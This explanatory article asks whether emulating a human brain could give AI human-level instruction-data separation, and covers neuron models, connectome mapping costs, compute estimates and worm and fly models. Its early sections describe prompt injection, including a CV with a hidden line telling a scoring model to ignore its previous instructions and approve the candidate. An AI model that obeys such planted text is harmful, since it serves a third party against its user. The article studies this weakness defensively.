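# Brain emulation as a route to human-level AI language ability: timelines, necessity and alternatives

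## What is the argument for modelling the brain to get human-level language ability?

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by running the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of biological detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to attempt it: basic research, faster testing of neurological and psychiatric treatments, and AI whose architecture mirrors the human one. A narrower reason is that people can usually tell an instruction they should follow from text they are only meant to read. Language models, the artificial neural networks behind chatbots, often fail to do this, even though developers train them first to predict text and then to follow instructions. If a faithful model of a human brain would have this ability, that seems like a reason to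 build one, depending on how far off such a model is and whether something simpler would work.

Suppose an assistant has to summarise a letter from a choir. The letter gives the dates of the spring concerts and asks whoever reads it to reply in French, because the new treasurer doesn't know English. A human assistant writes the summary in English and mentions that the choir would like replies in French. A language model may do the same, or it may write the whole summary in French.

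The human assistant keeps track of who wants what. The employer asked for a summary, while the secretary, writing for another purpose, asked for French replies, so the assistant treats the secretary's request as one more fact about the letter. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), describe people as weighing together what they see and hear, who is making the request, and what is appropriate to their role. A language model has only the text, and its training has made it likely to comply with anything that looks like a request.

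In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built test documents that each contained three harmless remarks like the choir secretary's. The remarks were worded as side comments, to-do notes or forwarded messages, and some concerned the language or format of the output. The model had to carry out one task on the document, such as translating it, without acting on the remarks. None of the commercial models they tested was fully robust, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

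The missing skill is acting on text that carries authority while treating all other text only as information, which researchers call instruction-data separation. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) measure it in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* by placing an unrelated instruction (the "probe") either among a task's instructions or in the text the task is performed on, then comparing the model's outputs. A model that separates well carries out the probe only when it is among the instructions. Wording alone can't show whether a piece of text is a command to the model. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a user who orders the model to output the word BLUE with a user who wants a summary of a webpage, where a nearly identical order is only part of the text to be summarized.

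The right behaviour is hardly in dispute. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses almost the same example in its guidance for Claude: if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them.

### The argument in steps

1. Some people reliably tell an instruction they should act on from text they should only take in as information.
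2. They do this with their brains, and a brain is a network of neurons.
3. So at least one neural network can do it.
4. An accurate enough computer model of such a brain would behave as the brain does, so it could do it too.

People make this argument in online discussions of AI security, sometimes adding a guess that a model of the brain may be a century away. The argument does not depend on that guess, and it is stronger when stated carefully.

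The argument is an existence proof, so step 1 has to be true of only some people. Schneier and Raghavan grant that scammers fool people all the time, but the argument still holds as long as a trained and attentive reader does well.

The phrase "neural network" can mean living tissue or software, and the argument should not rely on that ambiguity. Step 3 is about tissue. Step 4 moves from tissue to software, which requires a separate premise. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that shaped the field, supplies one. This is the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can compute any function that a physical system can compute. If brain activity is such a function, a computer can in principle compute it. The roadmap adds that this would not make the computation feasible in practice.

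People have to learn skills such as handling correspondence, and an emulation might or might not start with them. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which would show the full human range of behaviour and learning capacity, from an emulation of one individual brain, which would keep most of that brain's memories and skills. A generic emulation would need something like an upbringing before it could work as an assistant, whereas an emulation of an experienced secretary would already have the skills. Either version satisfies step 4, though the requirements for building them differ.

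The philosopher David Chalmers published a similar argument in 2010. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, sets out the steps: the human brain is a machine; we will be able to emulate it before long; if we do, there will be AI; so there will be AI before long, unless a "defeater" such as a global catastrophe intervenes. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries. His conclusion covers human-level intelligence as a whole and depends on a forecast, so it needs more defence than the letter's argument, which concerns only language ability and gives no date.

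The argument that an accurate brain model would separate instructions from data doesn't establish how long such a model would take to build, or whether a simpler design would do the same job. The argument is of practical interest mostly because of those two questions.

### Neurons, real and artificial

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and, when enough arrive together, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels along the cell's fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it typically releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength, and experience changes both their strength and their pattern. Learning and memory depend on this change, which is called plasticity.

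A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. This wiring diagram does not determine what the circuit does. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers cannot work out firing rates, the timing of activity or the properties of the synapses from connectivity alone, so they also need recordings from living brains. The model would also need plasticity, because a model whose synapses never change might respond sensibly to the choir's letter but could learn nothing from it.

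Artificial neural networks keep only a little of this biology. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number calculated from the sum. The weights correspond roughly to synaptic strengths, and training adjusts them. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on scales from pure simulation to full emulation. Typical artificial networks rank lowest for variety of cell types, because they have only one, and for timing, because they don't model time.

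### How a language model takes in a letter

A language model's software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called an embedding. Layers of artificial neurons then transform each list using information from the others, and the model produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

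In the choir example, the input might consist of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request for a summary and the letter, joined end to end. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that text from sources with different levels of trust goes into a single sequence of tokens, that the same layers process all of it, and that the architecture has no hard boundary between instructions and data. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) explain that a conventional model gives a token the same embedding whether it belongs to a command or a document, so the model must use context to distinguish the two.

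Developers add role tags to mark whether a stretch of text comes from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. But when a user pastes a letter into a chat message, the letter and the user's request fall under the same tag. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) studied a mild consequence of this in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*. They gave 20 models messages containing a pasted text to edit, with a casual remark typed underneath. All 20 sometimes worked the remark into the edited text. When the remark was about having barely slept, DeepSeek V4 Pro returned a technical question that now contained a sentence beginning "After a sleepless night". The remark contained no instruction, so the model's mistake was failing to recognise where the pasted text ended.

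Attackers can exploit the same weakness. In prompt injection, someone places text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job candidate whose CV will be scored by a recruiter's model. The candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the technique to phishing, because a third party slips misleading text into a conversation between a user and an AI. The French summary comes about in much the same way, though the choir secretary did not intend to manipulate the model.

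### Emulation and simulation

Step 4 speaks of an "accurate enough" model, and the field has a distinction that makes this more precise. For Sandberg and Bostrom, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They also offer a formal version. Let a system have a state $x(t)$, inputs $I$ and outputs $O(t)$, with

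$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

Another system, with state $X(t)$ and rules $F$ and $G$, simulates the original if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. A simulation is an emulation if it also has $F = f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states, so that its outputs match because its inner workings do.

Taken strictly, this standard would probably exclude brains, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and a chaotic system soon diverges from any copy that started out slightly different. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. That is enough for the letter, since the emulated secretary only has to write a summary that the real secretary could have written, even if the wording differs.

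Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but it would be a simulation. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so the model is likely to fail in situations unlike those in the diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

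The same reasoning explains why step 4 requires an emulation. A model fitted to a thousand of a secretary's old summaries might summarise ordinary letters perfectly and still fail on an unusual one, because it learned to match the summaries without acquiring whatever process produced them.

The builders of an emulation would also not need to explain the skill, such as how readers keep a letter's requests apart from their employer's. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that emulating a brain requires a database of its parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, but little understanding of the whole. This approach relies on another assumption, which they call scale separation, that below some level of detail the brain's finer workings don't matter to behaviour. If no such level exists, they write, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

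### Copying the brain, borrowing from it or ignoring it

Copying a brain is only one way to use the fact that brains can produce human-level language. In what is usually called brain-inspired AI, designers borrow a principle from neuroscience and implement it however they like, without reproducing any particular brain. For instance, they might study source monitoring, the human ability to judge where a piece of information came from, and try to give a language model a component that does similar work. This approach does require some understanding of how the brain performs the function they want to borrow.

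Developers can also separate instructions from data without modelling the brain. ASIDE is inspired by ordinary computing, where keeping executable memory separate from other memory protects against several kinds of attack. It splits the embedding of every data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, but leaves instruction tokens unchanged. "Answer in French" therefore enters the network as different numbers depending on whether it is a user's instruction or text in an email. The surrounding software has to know in advance which text is which, as an email program does.

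The borders between these approaches are not sharp. Language models descend from simplified models of neurons, so even an engineer who never thinks about the brain uses an idea borrowed from it. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of modelling detail is also continuous. It runs from "classic AI", which has no neurons, through networks of averaged neural activity much like artificial neural networks, down to single molecules and quantum interactions.

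### What would test each step

Step 1 is a claim about human performance that experiments on readers and on targets of deception can test. Steps 2 and 3 assume little more than ordinary biology, though their relevance to software depends partly on how far language models already process language as the brain does. Step 4 depends on what a model of a human brain would have to include, and on how much of a brain, human or animal, researchers can model today.

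Forecasters disagree widely about how long it would take to build the model. Whether a simpler design would be enough depends on how often current language models confuse instructions with data, why they do so, and whether changes to training, architecture or the surrounding software can correct this without a brain model. Such a fix would remove this particular reason for emulating a brain, but it would not settle the wider arguments for and against building AI from the brain, including those about safety.

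## What would it take to emulate a human brain?

To emulate an experienced secretary's brain, researchers would have to record how neurons behave in a living brain, map how they connect in a dead one, and build a computer model that fits both sets of measurements. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and most of the rest in the cerebellum. The number of synapses is much less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain.

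Mapping a human brain seems to be limited by money and equipment. Recording its activity is harder, because there may be no physical way to follow every neuron. The model also needs rules for learning, which nobody can yet measure across an intact brain.

### Recording the living brain

Recordings supply settings that the wiring can't, such as how fast each neuron fires. Researchers can also hold back some recordings and check whether the finished model predicts them. An ideal recording would catch every spike of every neuron. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), assumes 200 measurements per neuron per second, or 17.2 trillion a second for a human brain. That is almost nine million times the rate of the largest recordings of individual neurons so far, which measure about a million cells in the mouse cortex twice a second.

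Methods that work from outside the skull can't distinguish single cells. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, and even at a resolution of one cubic millimetre, each measurement averages tens of thousands of neurons. The blood response also takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, so more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image. EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp, is fast enough but blends the activity of millions of cells.

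An electrode beside a neuron can detect individual spikes. During brain operations, surgeons have inserted thin silicon probes called Neuropixels and recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Such recordings of 685 neurons from eight people listening to speech showed that individual cells responded to particular consonants, vowels or pitches. But each probe records only the cells next to it and damages tissue when inserted, so covering the whole brain would take more implants than the tissue could tolerate.

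The million-cell recordings in mice use light. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so researchers give the neurons a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and film the glow through a window in the skull. The glow changes too slowly to show every spike. Brain tissue also scatters light, so the best microscopes reach only 1 to 1.3 millimetres deep, while a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Newer proteins respond directly to voltage and show single spikes, but they are dim, and a recent recording in mice covered just over 300 neurons. Both techniques normally require genetic modification, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider them unusable in people at present.

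They conclude that recording the activity of every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible. Nobody has recorded 90 percent of the neurons at once even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 300. The proposed alternative is to measure both structure and activity in small animals, learn how structure predicts activity, and then infer the activity of human neurons from a map of a dead brain. Schons calls this approach speculative and "surprisingly underexplored".

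One experiment in *C. elegans* shows why the inference may be hard. Researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while imaging the others, to measure how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't follow the routes predicted from the wiring diagram, because some chemical messengers spread outside the synapses. A map of a human brain would need enough chemical detail to predict such effects.

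### Mapping the wiring after death

In electron microscopy, the established method, technicians soak the dead brain in chemicals that fix its structure. They cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each section with a beam of electrons, which shows single synapses. Software then aligns the images into a stack and traces every neuron from one section to the next. The software can mistakenly split one neuron into several fragments or merge two neurons into one, so human proofreaders scroll through the images looking for both errors.

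A cubic millimetre of brain tissue imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres contains $10^{15}$ voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at two bytes per voxel the raw images would fill about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that finishing the imaging within ten years would take around 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

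The largest piece of human brain imaged this way is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, removed during an epilepsy operation. Software identified some 16,000 cells in it. When the data were first released, experts had fully proofread 104 of them, spending more than 3.5 hours on each. At that pace, proofreading a human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. The true figure is presumably higher, because a block this small contains only part of most neurons.

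Expansion microscopy replaces the electron microscope with an ordinary light microscope. Light microscopes are simpler, but they blur anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, and many parts of a neuron are ten or twenty times smaller than that. So the technician enlarges the tissue instead:

1. A water-absorbing gel, similar to the filling of a nappy, soaks into a block of fixed brain and sets.
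2. Chemicals loosen the tissue so that it can stretch.
3. Water makes the gel swell, which moves the molecules apart but keeps their arrangement.
4. A second gel and a second swelling bring the enlargement to as much as twentyfold in each direction.
5. Fluorescent antibodies attach to chosen proteins, and the microscope images the block.

After a twentyfold expansion, two points that were 20 nanometres apart are 400 nanometres apart, which a light microscope can resolve. The antibodies matter as much as the enlargement because they can show which receptors a synapse has. Electron microscopes produce grey images that show where a synapse is but very little of its chemistry. Current protocols for expanded tissue can label about 20 proteins.

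Expansion is still slow, though. LICONN, a version of the technique with a resolution of about 20 nanometres, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, already read out voxels 56 times faster, at a coarser resolution. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's tissue preparation, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years, which would be a large but not absurd industrial project. Nobody has yet tried expansion on anything close to the size of a human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues list uneven swelling and differences between batches as unsolved problems.

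### What a human map would cost

Schons estimates that the first connectome, published for *C. elegans* in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on small animals such as fruit flies cost about $100 per neuron. A human map at that price would cost $8.6 trillion. Lowering the total to around $1 billion would require a price of $0.01 per neuron, a further drop by a factor of 10,000.

Most of the money pays for proofreading, and larger neurons take longer to check. A fruit fly neuron takes a proofreader 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, with its many long branches, can take 40 hours or more. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. (A 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust works out lower, at $100 to $300 for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons.)

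Two recent developments address this. PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, uses a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how plausible the resulting shape is for a real neuron, and the tool rejects implausible joins. According to Schons, it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It gives each cell its own combination of marker proteins, called a barcode, which antibodies make visible as a distinctive colour. Software can then match two fragments of a neuron even across a gap in the images. E11 Bio has demonstrated the idea, but not at the scale of a whole brain.

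An 80-fold saving would cut the cost from $1,000 to about $12 per neuron. That is close to the $10 that Schons gives as the target for a $1 billion mouse map, but more than a thousand times the one-cent target for a human map. Removing proofreading entirely would not be enough either, because the costs of imaging, tissue processing and storage would remain. Schons assumes that proofreading will be "basically automated" and still estimates about $100 billion for the first human map, or a little over $1 per neuron, which is about a hundred times the target. His optimistic budget of tens of billions of dollars for a complete human emulation therefore depends on imaging becoming much cheaper too.

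### How detailed should the model be?

The simplest spiking model in common use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats the whole cell as a single point with one changing quantity, the voltage $V$ across its membrane:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t).$$

Here $I(t)$ is the current arriving through the synapses, $R$ is the membrane's resistance, and $\tau$, usually a few tens of milliseconds at most, sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$. Excitatory inputs push the voltage up and inhibitory ones push it down. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the program registers a spike, sends it to the connected neurons and resets the voltage. The programmer has to add this threshold rule because the equation alone doesn't produce spikes.

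A Hodgkin-Huxley model includes the mechanism behind the spike. It tracks the channels through which charged atoms cross the membrane:

$$C \frac{dV}{dt} = I(t) - \bar g_{\text{Na}}\, m^3 h\,(V - E_{\text{Na}}) - \bar g_{\text{K}}\, n^4 (V - E_{\text{K}}) - g_{\text{L}}(V - E_{\text{L}}).$$

$C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and the three subtracted terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each $g$ is a conductance, and each $E$ is the voltage at which the corresponding current would stop. The variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ describe how far the channels' gates are open, on a scale from 0 to 1. They follow their own equations, which depend on $V$. When the voltage rises far enough, sodium gates open and the incoming sodium raises the voltage further. Slower gates then shut off the sodium and let potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. The equations produce both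 the shape of the spike and the pause after it.

Both models can still treat the neuron as a point, but a real neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, the branches that extend from its cell body. Inputs to the same branch can interact before they reach the cell body. Compartmental models divide the neuron into segments with separate voltages and let current flow between them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a point neuron takes about 0.3 million FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second), while a neuron with five compartments takes about 4 million. Modellers could add still finer detail by simulating individual proteins and their shapes.

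Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. The way to find out would be to measure everything in one small brain, build a very detailed model of it, and remove details until the predictions get worse. No dataset that complete exists, and several different settings of the same model often fit recordings from undisturbed brains equally well. Details that might be necessary include hormones, signalling peptides, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Schons would include wiring, activity, plasticity, and at least some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like systems in any viable emulation. He also warns that accurate models might need hundreds of molecular labels.

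This uncertainty makes scanning risky, because the level of detail in the model determines what the scan has to capture, and the scan destroys the brain. If a protein that nobody stained for turns out to matter, researchers can't scan the same brain again to measure it.

### How complex is one human neuron?

Point models might be enough if human neurons did little more than add up their inputs. In the preprint *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2024), Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues tested how far human neurons depart from this by measuring how hard it is for a small artificial neural network to imitate one. The journal PNAS published the study in July 2026 as *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*.

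The researchers began with detailed computer models of 24 pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, 12 from rats and 12 from humans. They ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each model, with random input arriving through synapses spaced one micrometre apart along its dendrites. They adjusted the input so that every neuron fired about once a second, which kept differences in firing rate from distorting the comparison. They then trained a network with three layers of 128 units to predict whether the neuron would spike in each millisecond.

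They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen moment with a spike as likelier to contain one than a randomly chosen moment without. A perfect network scores 1 and a guessing one 0.5. The Functional Complexity Index converts this into a scale on which neurons that are harder to imitate score higher:

$$\text{FCI} = \frac{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big)}{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-0.9)\big)}.$$

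An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. The human neurons averaged 0.380 and the rat neurons 0.224. In the individual scores, which Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues released with the trained networks as *FCI neuron TCNs*, the lowest human score (0.31) is above the highest rat score (0.25). Because the scale is logarithmic, the averages correspond to AUCs about 0.006 below a perfect 1 for human neurons and 0.003 below for rat neurons. By this measure, the human cells were about twice as hard to imitate, though the small network did well on both.

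The total area of the dendrites and the behaviour of NMDA receptors accounted for much of the difference. When the researchers gave all 24 neurons rat synapses, the gap between the species shrank but did not disappear, and dendritic area alone explained 74 percent of the variance in the scores. NMDA receptors pass more current when the voltage around them is already high, so inputs arriving together on one branch amplify each other. In a human neuron model with human synapses, the response steepened sharply once about 35 synapses on a branch were active together.

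The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), draws broader conclusions than the experiment supports. It compares human neurons with those of "other mammals", though rats were the only other species in the study. A neuron that is harder to imitate also does not necessarily contribute more to thought. The measurements came from simulated neurons whose dendrites lacked the sodium and calcium channels that living dendrites have, so real human neurons may be more complex than these scores suggest. The index also depends on the choice of network, although Aizenbud and colleagues found nearly the same ranking when they tested some of the neurons with shallower and deeper networks.

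The results are a reason to doubt that point neurons are enough for emulation. In *What can a neuron compute* (2026), a model neuron also did markedly worse on computational tasks when the researchers collapsed its dendrites or removed their nonlinear mechanisms. Modellers might instead replace each neuron with a small trained network, since these networks performed well. Each released network takes up 59 megabytes, so 86 billion of them would need about 5 exabytes, roughly a thousand times the memory that a conventional detailed model would need. This approach would save memory only if neurons of the same type shared networks. The networks would still be simulations of neurons, with the same risk of failing on unfamiliar inputs as any other simulation.

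### Chips and memory

The more detailed of Zanichelli and colleagues' two reference cases uses five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. The model advances in 0.1-millisecond steps, or 10,000 steps per second. Each neuron takes about 3.45 million FLOP/s, so 86 billion neurons need $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. Each synapse takes about eight operations per step, or 80,000 FLOP/s, so 170 trillion synapses need $1.36 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s. The total is about $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, 98 percent of it for synapses.

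Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs $67 \times 10^{12}$ ordinary operations per second, which gives

$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{19}}{67 \times 10^{12}} \approx 200{,}000 \text{ chips}.$$

The H100's much higher advertised speeds apply to multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which language models do constantly. A brain model mostly can't use those speeds because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. The synapse count is also at the low end of the possible range. With 1,000 trillion synapses, the total would be nearly six times higher.

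Moving the data is harder than doing the arithmetic. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes and the program reads all of them at every step, the chips have to move 27 exabytes a second. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second, so this would take about nine million of them. Schons also identifies memory, rather than computing speed, as the main computational bottleneck.

Most of that work is unnecessary. Human cortical neurons often average only 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, so almost every synapse is idle at any given step. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, using one calculation of about 100 operations to work out how far its state has decayed since the last update. At one spike per second, the computing needed per synapse drops from 80,000 FLOP/s to 100. The neurons then account for most of the computing, and the total falls to about $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s,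 or some 5,000 chips. Sending spikes between chips would add to this, perhaps several times over.

After that saving, the number of chips depends mainly on storage, since the state of an idle synapse still has to stay in memory. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes, and the extra variables for long-term learning roughly double this. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a model of 3 to 5 petabytes needs about 37,000 to 62,000 chips. A lower estimate, of 10,000 to 40,000, has also appeared in online discussion of emulation. It relies on two kinds of compression:

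| What the model stores | Memory | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| All synapses, with long-term learning | about 5 petabytes | 62,000 |
| The same, with many of the numbers at half precision | about 3.5 petabytes | 44,000 |
| The same, with the weakest synapses deleted | 1 to 2 petabytes | 12,500 to 25,000 |

Half precision keeps only about three significant digits, which is probably enough for most quantities but perhaps not for voltages close to the firing threshold or slow changes that build up over hours. If the learning variables stay at full precision, the second row rises to about 4.5 petabytes and 56,000 chips. Deleting synapses is more doubtful. The lower figures require removing roughly half of them or more, which assumes that weak synapses contribute little, and nobody has tested that assumption in a detailed brain model. Without deletion, 40,000 chips is closer to a minimum than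 a maximum.

### Why plasticity is the hardest part

All these estimates are for running a model whose rules are already known. Physiologists have measured single cells for decades, so the rules for how a neuron responds over milliseconds are fairly well understood, but the rules for how experience changes synapses are not well understood.

Plasticity operates on several timescales. Synapses strengthen or weaken for up to a few seconds after a burst of activity, and the reference case above includes these brief changes. Changes that last for hours or longer depend on chains of chemical reactions and on the cell making new proteins. Over days and weeks, synapses also appear and disappear.

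Modellers do have formulas for the long-lasting changes. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the change $\Delta w$ in a synapse's strength depends on the interval $\Delta t$ between a spike in the sending neuron and one in the receiving neuron:

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} A_+\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \text{if the sender fires first } (\Delta t > 0) \\ -A_-\, e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \text{if the receiver fires first } (\Delta t < 0). \end{cases}$$

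A synapse whose spikes help to trigger the receiving neuron gets stronger, and one whose spikes arrive too late gets weaker. Computing these changes for every synapse would add only about a thousandth to the $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s above. But researchers derived the formulas for these changes by stimulating neurons in artificial patterns, often in slices of tissue, and it isn't clear that the formulas hold for the irregular activity of a living brain. The formulas also leave out sleep, stress, hormones and genetic differences, all of which affect what people remember.

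To find better rules, a researcher would want to measure the strength of many synapses, let the animal learn something for a few hours, and then measure the same synapses again. Electron and expansion microscopy can measure synapses in bulk, but they destroy the tissue, which rules out a second measurement. Microscopes for living brains can measure the same synapses repeatedly, but only in small patches near the surface. Comparing a trained animal with an untrained one doesn't solve the problem, because their wiring already differed before the training. Neurons grown in a dish allow controlled experiments, but they lack sleep, hormones and an environment to learn about.

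Errors in the learning rules would also be hard to notice. A mistake in the millisecond equations would probably show up at once as silence or something like a seizure. A model with slightly wrong learning rules might behave normally for an hour and then drift, so researchers would have to run it for weeks to detect the error. Benzodiazepines, a class of anxiety drugs, show how selective such a fault can be, because a person who has taken one may talk sensibly and later remember little of the conversation.

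### What a frozen model could do with language

Because of these difficulties, a first human model might well leave out long-term plasticity, freezing every synapse at the strength the scan recorded. An accurate scan would preserve an adult's vocabulary, grammar and working habits, which are stored mainly in long-term synaptic strengths. The sentence a person is reading and the employer's request for a summary last for seconds or minutes in ongoing activity and brief synaptic changes. So a frozen copy of an experienced secretary might still be able to read the choir's letter, recognise that the request for French replies was not an order from the employer, and write the summary in English.

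The frozen model would not remember the letter afterwards. In a longer conversation it could follow each exchange, but it would forget a name, a correction or a new instruction as soon as other matters displaced it. An order from the employer to forward all future choir letters would last only as long as the activity that held it. Some people with severe amnesia can also hold a conversation and forget it within minutes, but they can still learn new skills through practice, which the frozen model could not.

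A language model's weights are also fixed while it answers a user. It keeps track of a conversation because the surrounding software stores the text and supplies it again for each new word. Engineers could give a frozen brain model a written record too, but the model would have to reread it at human speed.

All of this assumes a scan of one adult who could already read. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough coverage. Pooled wiring is unlikely to preserve anyone's vocabulary, and a model with fixed connections could never learn one, so a generic emulation would need working plasticity before it could read the letter.

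## How much of a brain can be modelled today?

Researchers have modelled every neuron in a fruit fly's brain and run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. Neither is an emulation, and nobody has emulated even the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The best animal models start from a measured connectome and reproduce a few behaviours or patterns of activity. The human-sized networks use estimated or random wiring, and none of them understands language.

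### The worm

John White and colleagues published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986 after 15 years of work, during which they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed micrographs. The diagram contains about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, through which current passes directly from one cell to the next. It combines sections from five animals, including a larva and a male. (Many sources give the worm 302 neurons, while Zanichelli and colleagues count 300.)

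Modellers had to find the connection strengths and the cells' electrical properties elsewhere. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University modelled the circuits that control the worm's movement. According to a history of these projects in the magazine Asterisk, the team used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm respond to a poke on the head as a real one would. The values were therefore fitted to the behaviour the team wanted to reproduce, and nobody had measured them in a worm.

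OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, aimed to build a complete virtual worm. Its software connects model neurons, some of the Hodgkin-Huxley type, to a simulated body. Physiologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the developers estimated many values from similar channels in other species. They compare the model's movements with tracking data from real worms, and its neural activity with calcium recordings. The virtual worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so the worm cannot react to touch or smell.

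BAAIWorm, which another group published in 2024, adds the missing feedback. The worm's body, which has 96 muscles, moves through simulated fluid, and what the worm senses there affects its neurons. The model has 136 neurons, each divided into segments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The developers checked five neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and based the other neurons' parameters on cells with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the neurons' activity resembled those in calcium recordings.

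The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. It moves forward less well when the developers remove its synapses or the branches of its neurons, which suggests that the movement depends partly on the circuit. But BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the nervous system, and its developers set the synapse strengths to whatever made the model fit. No worm model includes neuropeptides, signalling molecules of which the real worm has more than 300.

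These models are held back by a lack of recordings to fit, not by computing power. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The best recordings capture about half of the neurons at once in a worm that is held still and, by Schons's count, less than a third in one that can move freely. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into loops that tracking software can't follow. Pooling data from many worms also has limits, because 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

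In 2011 David Dalrymple, who planned to probe the worm's neurons with light, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He abandoned the project in 2012. Critics of brain emulation often cite this lack of progress. Schons replies that small animals can be harder to record than animals with many more neurons. That explains the trouble with tracking, but the unknown synaptic strengths and missing neuropeptides are problems in larger brains too.

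### The fruit fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. The first version took 33 person-years of proofreading. That same year Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the map into a working model. (Shiu is also a co-author of Zanichelli and colleagues' report.)

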